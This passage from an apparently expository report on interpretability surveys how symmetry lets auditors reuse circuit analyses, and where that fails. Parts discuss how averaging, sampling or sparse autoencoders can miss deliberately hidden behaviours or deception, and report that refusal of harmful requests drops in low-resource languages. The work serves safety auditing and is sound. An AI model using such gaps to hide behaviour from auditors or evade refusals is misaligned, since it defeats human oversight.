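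| Model | R² for position, estimated from activations | R² for similarity of activations, predicted from angle | Harmonics in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.928 | 0.581 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.905 | 0.490 | Yes |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.904 | 0.484 | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.865 | 0.440 | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.898 | 0.395 | Yes |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.836 | 0.238 | Borderline |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.634 | 0.072 | No |

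The first two columns of numbers measure different things. The activations of Mistral Large 2 contain enough information to place most objects well, but the angle between two objects explains only half of the variation in how similar their activations are. Some of the remaining variation reflects whether each object is a star or a constellation.

The sphere also depends on the prompt. With general prompts, such as "X was first observed by", Berdnikov and Liokumovich found almost no trace of it in the eight leading components. A model can evidently give accurate positions without representing them on a sphere, since gpt-oss-120b had hardly any sphere but could give the coordinates of over 70% of the objects they asked about to within one degree.

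Storan and colleagues also looked for the sphere in word statistics. They found a blurred version in four old stargazing guides. They had picked these from 24 astronomy books because words for objects near each other tended to occur together in them. That selection made some resemblance to a sphere likely. The Wikipedia sample had no such tendency. So there is less evidence that text statistics produce the sphere than that they produce the circle of months.

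### What the averages leave out

Seven values describe most of the 78-value table for months, and 19 describe most of the 300-value table for chords. Those 19 values would be a reasonable summary of how Bach's chords go together.

An auditor looking for exceptions would be more interested in the variation that the averages miss, which is 13% for months and 18% for chords. As with the averaging test on weights, the overall score doesn't show whether this variation is spread over all the pairs or comes mostly from one, so the auditor would have to check the residual of each pair.

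Part of the remainder is noise from limited data. Storan and colleagues tested this by using some chorales to predict the chord vectors of others. With 12 chorales, the 19-value table did better than any alternative, and the unaveraged table needed about 50 chorales to match it. But with half the collection, the unaveraged table did slightly better, which suggests that averaging also removes a little real structure that becomes measurable once there is enough data.

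### What a circle shows about the model's computation

These results describe how a model arranges concepts in its representations, but they don't establish that it uses those concepts symmetrically. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, for example, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that it computes "six months after August" by ordinary base-10 addition.

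Prieto and colleagues distinguish between circles that come from correlations in the data and circles that a network learns because its task requires the coordinates. They trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another. No pair of cities appeared twice, so correlations could not have produced a map, but the network still learned one. It was still 93% accurate when the researchers kept only the two map coordinates in its city vectors, but accuracy fell to 22% when they removed only those two. An auditor can use the same test on a circle or sphere to check whether the model relies on it.

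The shape is also easy to overinterpret. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models, where a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might represent Monday night or uncertainty about the day. When they moved activations around the circle at a steady speed in an early layer, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour that Llama predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than around it.

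For weekdays, the relevant group is therefore at most the seven shifts from one day to another, not all rotations of a circle. Colours or temperatures may be different. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that outputs change smoothly as researchers move activations along the curves for such concepts, but Gupta and colleagues point out that the layer matters, since even the weekday circle gave smooth changes when they moved activations in layers close to the output.

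One of their experiments is encouraging for an auditor who wants to carry a result from one member to another. They took thousands of web excerpts that ended in a weekday and substituted each of the other six days. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven activations together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter of a single weekday's activations from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. So the effect of a context on "Monday" is a good first estimate of its effect on "Tuesday", at least within the plane of the circle.

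### Abstract concepts

Months, weekdays, chords and stars have an order or a distance that exists outside the model. Auditors care more about concepts such as deception or the intention to help, and it isn't clear what transformation would turn one intention into the next. Storan and colleagues describe their assumption as "a strong structural property that many word families will simply not have".

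Emotions are the closest case so far. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found that emotion words form a rough circle when plotted by valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). The researchers fitted the axes to the model's own ratings of the words. Any list of emotions that varies in both respects will spread out on such a plot. A symmetry would also require a way to replace each emotion with another that leaves the relations among them nearly unchanged.

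The choice of words also affects the measured geometry. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), 93 of 171 emotions fell on the negative side of a Gemma model's main axis. Human ratings of the same words predicted an even stronger tilt, so the paper attributes it to the word list rather than the model. Anyone can tell whether a list of months is complete, but there is no agreed list of emotions or intentions, so an auditor can't tell a missing member from one that nobody thought to include.

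## Language models: symmetry in circuits

A language model could represent the months as points on a perfect circle and still process each month with different components. Before studying one circuit and skipping related ones, an auditor would therefore need evidence about the components themselves. The evidence would have to show that, for a defined set of input changes, such as translating a prompt or replacing one number with another, the model handles every version with the same components or with separate components whose weights match. If the components were shared, the auditor would have only one circuit to study.

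In either case the auditor has to intervene, because a component can be active on two inputs and affect the output on only one of them. The usual intervention is activation patching. For example, a researcher runs a model on "23 + 45 =" and stores the activations for 23, then runs it on "31 + 45 =" and overwrites the activations for 31 with the stored ones. If the answer changes from 76 to 68, those activations carried the first number.

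### Addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. A model that had memorised every answer would confront an auditor with 10,000 separate facts. Instead, all three represent a number a approximately by nine values: a itself, plus

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

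Each T gives a circle that returns to its starting point after T steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a helix.

On the circle with T = 10, adding one to a number turns it by 36 degrees, the same step as in the family of ten curve detectors. To add 23 and 45, the model can add their angles. The number 23 is at 3 × 36 = 108 degrees and 45 is at 180, so the sum is at 288 degrees, the position of every number that ends in 8. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 82.8 and 162 degrees, and their sum, 244.8, is the position of 68 and 168. The plain value a can distinguish 68 from 168. This procedure is known as the Clock algorithm, and an auditor who understood it would have one rule for all 10,000 problems.

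To test the helix, the researchers rebuilt the first number's activations from the nine values alone and patched them into the model. The table shows how much this raised the model's score for the right answer, compared with patching in the real activations or their nine leading principal components.

| Task | Real activations | Nine principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
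| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix works nearly as well for subtraction as for addition. It does worse than the principal components for division, multiplication and solving the equation, so the model may use something about the numbers that the helix leaves out. Findings about how the model represents numbers in addition would therefore apply only partly to multiplication.

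Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J. A few attention heads move the two helices to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. With 1% of the neurons working normally and the rest fixed at their averages, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. The researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, but they suspect it uses an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

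The patching experiments also used only problems that GPT-J answers correctly. This excluded the 19.5% of the 10,000 problems that it gets wrong, where an exception would be most likely to appear.

A model can also use its arithmetic components on text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Researchers at Anthropic found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. These features are active on "36 + 59", and also when the model predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer is 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with the ones for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence of a shared component, though the model needs other features to recognise that a citation requires addition.

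### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer case of one mechanism that serves many inputs. When text has a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line will break. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this well by the third line for widths from 15 to 150 characters.

The model represents the number of characters so far in the line, i, and the width of earlier lines, k, as positions along two curves. One attention head's weights slide one curve along the other so that the two match best when k is slightly larger than i. The head then attends to the previous line break, which signals that the current line is nearly full.

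Ideally, the match depends only on k − i, the difference between the count and the line width, so a count of 40 in a 45-character line gives the same result as a count of 90 in a 95-character line. This is the weight condition again. 150 possible counts and 150 possible widths give 22,500 pairs but only 299 differences. The symmetry is approximate because the model represents large counts less precisely than small ones.

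A single head can't determine how many characters remain. The first one gives similar outputs when 5 or 17 remain, and other heads with different offsets resolve the ambiguity. Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that these other heads must exist after understanding one of them. An auditor would want to make similar predictions about a feature family after understanding one member.

Interventions supported the account. When the researchers overwrote the count with the average activation for a different count, the predicted line break moved. Removing the few dimensions that hold the count had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

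They also found an exception. Some of the counting heads respond to the string @@, which appears in listings of changes to code, where a line count may need to start somewhere other than the last line break. Inserting @@ into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had a moderate effect and a few, mainly from code, had a severe one. Testing every line width on ordinary prose would not have revealed these effects.

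The result may not hold for other models either. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer through training and found that, early on, removing the dimensions that would later hold the count had no effect. An auditor therefore can't assume that an early version of a model works like the final one.

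### One circuit in several languages

Translation between languages is the transformation with the most evidence. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They traced its computation with a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder. The transcoder's features replace the model's neurons, and their effects on later layers can be measured.

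The circuits shared features for "small" and for the idea of an opposite. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and selected a word in that language. The researchers described the shared part as invariant and the language-specific parts as equivariant.

The researchers tested each part by replacing it. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in the language of the prompt, even though the new features came from an English prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. However, the synonym experiment needed six times the features' normal activation, so the features probably weren't the whole mechanism.

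The circuits also matched less closely in their details than in their outline. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified circuit diagrams. The shared features for "large" also often promoted the English word more directly than its translations. An auditor who studied only the English circuit would have had the right outline but an incomplete list of features.

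Short prompts may understate how much the languages share. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary notes, compares the features active on English paragraphs and their French translations. The overlap was greater for the last sentence of a paragraph than for the first. Overlap between unrelated sentences showed the opposite trend, which suggests that the increase comes from shared meaning rather than stray activations.

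In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested whether the shared part exists only because English dominates the training data. They trained small models on five languages, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text, and another model on no English. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread across the languages. A feature scores 1 if it is equally active in all five languages, 0.43 if it is equally active in only two, and 0 if it is active in only one.

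In the 12-layer models, the scores were highest in the middle layers for every mixture of languages, including the one without English. Llama-3.2-1B had the same pattern, but a four-layer model didn't. Even in the larger models, the circuits for determiners, such as "the", were mostly specific to one language. The models also received many Arabic words in small fragments and used their first layers to reassemble them, so an auditor would have to study those layers separately.

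Grammar provides more evidence for shared components. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) identified features for concepts such as number, gender and tense in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Removing only the multilingual features reduced the performance of classifiers for these concepts almost to chance across languages. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found evidence, in a case study of two tasks, that English and Chinese share circuits where their grammar works the same way.

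Even when a model uses some of the same parts for different languages, it may not give the same answer in each. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues) describes models that correctly answer a question in English that requires using several facts in sequence, but fail the same question in another language. So if a model uses a shared circuit for opposites, an auditor can't assume that a safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, works the same way in every language.

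### New labels for the same answers

Changing the labels on a multiple-choice question from A, B, C and D to other letters doesn't change which answer is right. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used such changes to test their explanation of a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

The researchers found attention heads that attend to the label of the correct answer and raise that label's score. On ordinary questions, three dimensions were enough to describe how these heads select a label. The four labels formed the corners of a tetrahedron in this space, and they guessed that the dimensions represented an item's place in a list. If so, the explanation should work equally well for labels such as O, E, B and P.

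It only partly worked. Changing the punctuation between answers or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. With random capital letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did poorly at the task, and the heads did not seem to contribute. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the heads use both an item's place in the list and the particular letter.

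The circuit isn't fully symmetric even among A, B, C and D. Some heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, and most of the important MLP layers (the layers of ordinary neurons) contribute strongly for only one or two letters. A complete account of how the model chooses A would therefore leave out components it uses to choose C.

A smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla couldn't substitute for the large one because it chose the correct label 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 68% for the large model.

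### One circuit for two tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium that look quite different. In the first, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to predict "Matthew". In the second, it reads a list of three coloured objects and has to give the colour of one. Both tasks require the model to select one of several earlier words and copy it.

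The two circuits shared 25 of their 32 most important attention heads. In both, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly in the middle, where three "inhibition" heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name in the names task, while three other heads direct the copying heads towards the right object in the colours task.

The three inhibition heads were also active in the colours task, but they spread their signal over all the colours and slightly hurt performance. An auditor who had studied only the names task would probably have expected them to help. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted these heads and one other to behave as they do in the names task, accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the names circuit.

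This is strong evidence that an explanation can carry over from one task to another. Still, the researchers knew which heads to adjust because they had analysed both tasks in full.

### The reversal curse

Models fail to learn some symmetries of meaning. "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" implies that the ninth Chancellor was Olaf Scholz. Berglund and colleagues showed in *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”* that a model trained on the first form may be unable to answer a question that requires the second, which they called the reversal curse. They trained GPT-3 and Llama-1 on invented facts of the form "[name] is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and the models failed to give the name when asked who composed the work.

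The reversal curse comes at least partly from the training method. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that when A comes before B in a sentence, next-token prediction trains the model to produce B after A but not A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. In that model, training on forward facts gives positive values to one block of the weight matrix and leaves the block for reverse facts at zero, so the right answer to a reverse question scores no higher than the wrong ones.

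Changing the training method can help a model reverse facts without producing a shared mechanism for both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on many facts stated in both directions, but held back the reverse of some. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy on the held-back reversals was near 0%. Training the models to fill in hidden parts of the sentences raised accuracy on facts about fictional celebrities to 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B and 86.4% for BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions. When this training never hid the name that came first in a fact, accuracy was 0%.

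Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' activations for a fact and its reverse and found them far apart. In Gemma, a linear classifier couldn't tell whether a step between activations led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The model seemed to have stored each direction separately, though a nonlinear link between them remains possible. An auditor would be wrong to infer that one circuit answers both questions just because the model can answer them.

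The curse therefore remains a problem for next-token training in 2026, at least in models of this size. It affects facts learned in training, but models are much more flexible with facts given in the prompt. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2026) reports the first model design that overcomes the curse without specially prepared data or access to later words. The design learns to predict internal representations.

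### Checking transfer without a second full analysis

A computer can compare two circuits before anyone has explained the second. Sun (2025) compared circuits for addition in Gemma 2 2B in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*. Sun divided the problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each type, a program estimated the importance of more than 79,000 connections between components by measuring how much worse the model did without each one.

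Sun compared the types by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of importance. If three connections have importances of 9, 5 and 1 for one type and 90, 50 and 10 for another, the correlation is 1. If the order is reversed for one of the types, the correlation is −1.

Addition gives the same answer in either order, but Gemma did not follow this symmetry. It treated an eight-digit number plus a two-digit one differently from a two-digit number plus an eight-digit one. At a threshold of 0.6, the 64 problem types formed about five groups, and problems with a longer first number were mostly in a different group from those with a longer second number. Swapping the numbers changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases. At a threshold of 0.4, all the types formed one group, so they still share some important components.

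An auditor could use this comparison to decide which circuits need their own analysis. However, it compares the same connections in both cases, so if a model handled the two orders with separate but matching heads, the correlation would be low even though the symmetry was perfect. A high correlation also doesn't show that the shared components do the same thing, as the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium illustrate.

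Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test more directly whether two models solve a task in the same way. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the other model's. If both models use the same method, a model's activations should be closer to its own variant's only about half the time.

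The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of comparisons that the model's own variant wins. Each round has one comparison per model. In 100 rounds with 200 comparisons, the score is 0.9 if the variants win 110 comparisons and 0.05 if they win 195.

Sun and Toneva tried this on the names task that Merullo and colleagues had studied. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for the task and Pythia models share another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. An auditor might therefore be able to interpret a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the result to one with 2.8 billion.

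To make the variants, though, they had to know which components were outside each model's circuit, and they took this from the earlier research. The test can save the work of explaining a second circuit, but not the work of finding it. It also used 200 ordinary sentences, so it would probably miss a difference that appears only on rare inputs.

Separate training runs of the same design are easier to relate. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares nine runs of Pythia-70m. A sparse autoencoder trained on one run reconstructed another run's activations less accurately than using their average would. After McCann rotated the activations, with one rotation fitted for each pair of runs, the autoencoder reconstructed them almost as well as those from its own run. The rotation is a parameter symmetry, and it could let an auditor reuse one run's list of labelled features for another.

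The effects of components may not transfer as well. In a much smaller network, McCann used one run to predict how much each component would matter in another. The predicted and measured effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69, well short of the 0.99 standard McCann had set. McCann has not tested models with 10 billion or more parameters.

### Whether the shortcut has saved any work

These results measure accuracy, overlap between circuits and the effects of interventions. None measures labour saved in auditing a language model, so there is no figure to compare with the roughly threefold reduction in checking time for permutation networks. Finding the structure can also take a lot of work. Gurnee and colleagues call their geometric approach "expensive in researcher time", and their first attempts failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities.

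A test could start from one fully explained circuit and use two teams. The first would analyse a related circuit from scratch, while the second would predict its behaviour from the explained circuit and investigate only where the predictions failed. Both would then predict the effects of the same new interventions, including some on unusual inputs such as @@. Comparing the teams' errors and hours would show how much work the second team's method saved and what it missed.

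## Exceptions that a symmetry-based audit can miss

Olah and colleagues ended their 2020 paper on feature families by warning that "one unit may be wired up slightly differently, or have a small exception".

A scientist can usually accept that risk. If nine of ten curve detectors work as described and the tenth is slightly off, it is still true that InceptionV1 detects curves with rotated copies of one circuit. But an auditor may be trying to establish that a model never does some harmful thing, and one exception would make that conclusion false. Averaging over a family keeps what its members have in common and discards what is peculiar to any one of them, so an auditor who studies only the average will miss the kind of exception the audit was meant to find.

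Olah and colleagues were thinking of irregularities that arise by accident in training, but a behaviour that someone deliberately hid in a model might not follow any family pattern.

### Checking a sample of the family

Suppose a family has 1,000 members, one of them is deviant, and an auditor checks 30 members at random. Even if a check always exposes a deviant, the auditor has only a 3% chance of finding it. With ten deviants, the chance of missing all of them is

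(970/1000) × (969/999) × … × (961/991) ≈ 0.74.

To have a 95% chance of finding a deviant, the auditor would have to check 950 members if there is one deviant and about 260 if there are ten. Thirty clean results support the claim that most members fit the pattern, but they are weak evidence that all of them do. With 90 deviants in the family, the auditor would still draw 30 clean members about 6% of the time.

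Instead of choosing members at random, the auditor can have a computer compare every member's weights with the family pattern, then examine the 30 that fit worst. If a thorough study of one member takes 40 hours and a follow-up on a suspicious one takes 10, studying one member and following up on 30 takes 340 hours. An auditor who ignored the symmetry could study eight members in that time, with a 0.8% chance of including a single deviant. These hours are invented, but studying InceptionV1's ten curve detectors took months, so most members of a large family would probably never get a thorough study of their own. The ranking only helps if the exception shows up in the residual.

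Averages over inputs have the same problem as averages over members. Filan pointed out to Jason Gross that overall accuracy isn't the right measure for someone worried about a rare disaster. Gross replied that auditors can adapt compact proofs to this, because the proofs split the inputs into cases and bound the worst result in each. They can give a rare case as much weight as it deserves without changing the proof strategy, though the guarantee may become much weaker.

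### Explanations that fit only ordinary inputs

Averaging a family is one of many ways to simplify a network before interpreting it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified networks still match the originals on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. Its second attention layer does this by comparing vectors for different positions. The researchers simplified these vectors by keeping only the directions in which the vectors varied most on training examples.

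With four directions left, the simplified model matched almost 100% of the original's predictions on familiar nesting patterns. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The strongest directions seem to hold coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, while the model needs finer distinctions for the harder cases.

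A second simplification, in which Friedman and colleagues made each position attend only to its single best match, erred the other way. It reproduced the original model's behaviour well except on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. Like this second method, averaging weights over a symmetry doesn't depend on example inputs. It could also remove an exception and so produce a network that behaves better than the deployed one, and a safety auditor who examined the averaged network would then be wrongly reassured.

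The researchers also trained models to predict the next character of Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. This time they simplified attention heads individually. When the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function, simplifying a single outlier head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. An auditor who tested a few typical heads and assumed the rest were similar would have missed this one. However, these models were small, and more deeply nested Java produced no clear gap.

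This may be partly because a network can represent an important feature weakly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only two principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance.

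A related test is whether an explanation reproduces a model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, applied this test to circuits for the names task in GPT-2 Small, where the model has to work out which of two people received something. When they replaced the activity of everything outside each circuit with averages, the circuits agreed with the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

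An overall score would hardly reveal a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. In one test set, the model made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that reproduced none of them could still agree with the model 99.1% of the time. Once the researchers scored the errors separately, they could also find much of what was missing. When they restored selected attention heads that the best-known circuit for this task leaves out, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, and agreement on the correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

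Rarity doesn't explain all of the gap. On a set of science questions, errors made up 38.4% of the examples used to find a circuit for one model, yet a small circuit reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Some of the difference on such questions arises because the model is less sure of its wrong answers, so they are easier to disturb. The gap isn't universal, since one circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers.

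Better scoring would help, because the usual scores can mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that a standard faithfulness score can favour one circuit over another of the same size that reproduces the model's behaviour better. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers some protection against a different problem, by guaranteeing that a circuit will stay the same if someone makes a limited number of changes to the dataset. An auditor can be confident that such a circuit doesn't depend on a few odd examples. The method leaves components undecided if they are too unstable, and the paper warns that people could mistake a certified explanation for a complete one.

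### Features that silently stop firing

The auditor's tools can add exceptions of their own. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature, in a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B, that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" also represented that word's first letter. The researchers call this effect "feature absorption".

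The penalty on active features can lead an autoencoder to switch off a general feature on a word it should cover. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for whatever is specific to "short", so that the model's activation for the word contains s + w. An autoencoder with one feature for s and another for w needs both to reconstruct this activation. If its feature for "short" represents s + w instead, that feature alone can reconstruct the activation just as well, so training favours switching the general feature off.

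The exception was in the autoencoder's description of Gemma and not in Gemma itself, which still encoded that "short" begins with S. The feature for "short" had only about a fifth of the main feature's alignment with the S direction, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off had a large effect on the model's spelling answer, but hardly any effect after the researchers removed its S component.

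Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. They found more of it in larger and sparser autoencoders. They consider their measure conservative because it counts only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly dominates.

Because the S feature doesn't activate on "short", an auditor could report an exception that doesn't exist. A more dangerous error would be to miss deception, which could happen if the auditor uses a general deception feature as an alarm and a more specific feature has absorbed the case. Anyone can list the words that begin with S and check the feature on all of them, but there is no such list for deception.

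In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) developed a partial remedy. They had found a feature for female words in an autoencoder with 300 features, trained on a small model of children's stories. In a version with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which now had its own feature. A Matryoshka autoencoder consists of several nested autoencoders. The smallest has to rebuild the activations using only its own features, so its general features can't leave gaps for more specific features in the larger autoencoders to fill.

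This reduced absorption considerably but made reconstruction slightly less accurate. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that separate training runs may still not learn the same useful features.

An autoencoder can also keep what a family shares and drop what distinguishes its members, which is even closer to what averaging does. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this is the cheaper option. In their model, each member of a family is a shared direction of length 1 plus an individual part of length α, with all of these at right angles to one another. The autoencoder pays λ for each active feature, plus the squared error of its reconstruction. If k members are active at once, separate features cost λk. A single shared feature costs λ, but it loses the k individual parts, which adds α²k. The shared feature is therefore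 cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1).

With three active members and α = 0.3, this happens once λ exceeds 0.135. The prediction was accurate to within 15% in all 30 settings tested on artificial data. Autoencoders for a small language model, Pythia-160m, also had the family structure that the theory implies.

The same loss terms determine how large an exception must be before representing it lowers the autoencoder's loss. Suppose one member deviates from the family by an extra component of length β. Ignoring the deviation adds β² to the loss, while representing it with another active feature adds λ. At λ = 0.135, representing a deviation shorter than about 0.37 therefore doesn't lower the loss. A deviation left out this way remains in the reconstruction error, which an auditor can compute separately for each member.

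### Refusal in different languages

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A request and its translations form a family, so an auditor might hope to test refusal thoroughly in English and apply the result to other languages.

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the directions associated with refusal in activation space were roughly parallel across 14 languages. Yet the models refused much less reliably in some languages than in others, so they concluded that matching directions do not guarantee matching behaviour.

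*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) compared how often three models refused harmful requests across 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of these requests in the languages most common on the web and 43.9% in the least common ones. A direction learned from the common languages could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones in the less common languages. But harmful requests in the less common languages tended to score lower along this direction, so fewer of them reached the range where the models refuse.

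A made-up example shows why a test of the geometry would miss this. Suppose the model refuses any request that scores above 5, and in one language harmful requests score 8 and harmless ones score 2. In another language every score is 4 points lower, so harmful requests score 4, harmless ones score −2, and the model refuses neither. In both languages, the gap is still 6 points and the direction separates the two kinds of request perfectly.

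The shared direction was still useful. The researchers could use it to compare all 23 languages on one scale, and one or two labelled examples of each kind were often enough to set a much better threshold for a new language. Without it, an auditor would have to investigate each language from scratch.

Aziz and colleagues also tested whether a classifier calibrated on one of the less common languages would work on another. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier for Gemma averaged 0.912 on the language used for calibration and 0.908 on the others. For Llama, the averages were 0.804 and 0.628. Reusing the calibration therefore barely reduced performance for Gemma but reduced it substantially for Llama, and the researchers could tell this only because they had tested every pair of languages.

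The auditor's choice of which member to study also matters. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three languages and found that universality is a matter of degree, at least in the one model tested. Refusal directions carried over to other languages when they were learned from languages in which the model refuses fairly reliably, but not when they were learned from poorly protected languages.

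Researchers disagree about where the failure occurs. Wang and colleagues emphasised that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, while Aziz and colleagues argue that models often represent a request as harmful but don't refuse it. *Minionese* (2026) reports mostly the second kind of failure, with some of the first in the languages with the least training data. The answer may also differ between models, since *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that refusal was independent of language in some architectures but not in others. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports that languages that share safety-related neurons with English don't all share the same ones.

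Another group of exceptions involves types of harm. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that models refuse different types of harmful requests mostly as if through one shared mechanism, but predicts that gaps will remain for particular types.

### When the residual hides an exception

The best argument for symmetry-based audits is that subtracting the regular part makes an exception easier to see. In the earlier example with a hundred detectors, one changed weight left an entry in the residual 99 times as large as any other. But that example had no noise, a deviation in only one place and the correct group, and an audit of a real network may have none of these advantages.

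Random noise in the weights can hide small exceptions. Two families of 1,000 neurons have a million weights between them. If the regular part accounts for these weights except for normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the largest noise entry will be about 5. An exception of 10 is then obvious, but an exception of 3 is hard to find because chance alone produces about 2,700 entries at least that large. A computer can change each of these weights in turn and measure the effect on the output. This would shorten the list, but it would miss effects that don't appear on the test inputs. An auditor could instead bound the combined effect of all the noise and compare it with the network's margin, but that bound can be too weak to use when the noise has no structure.

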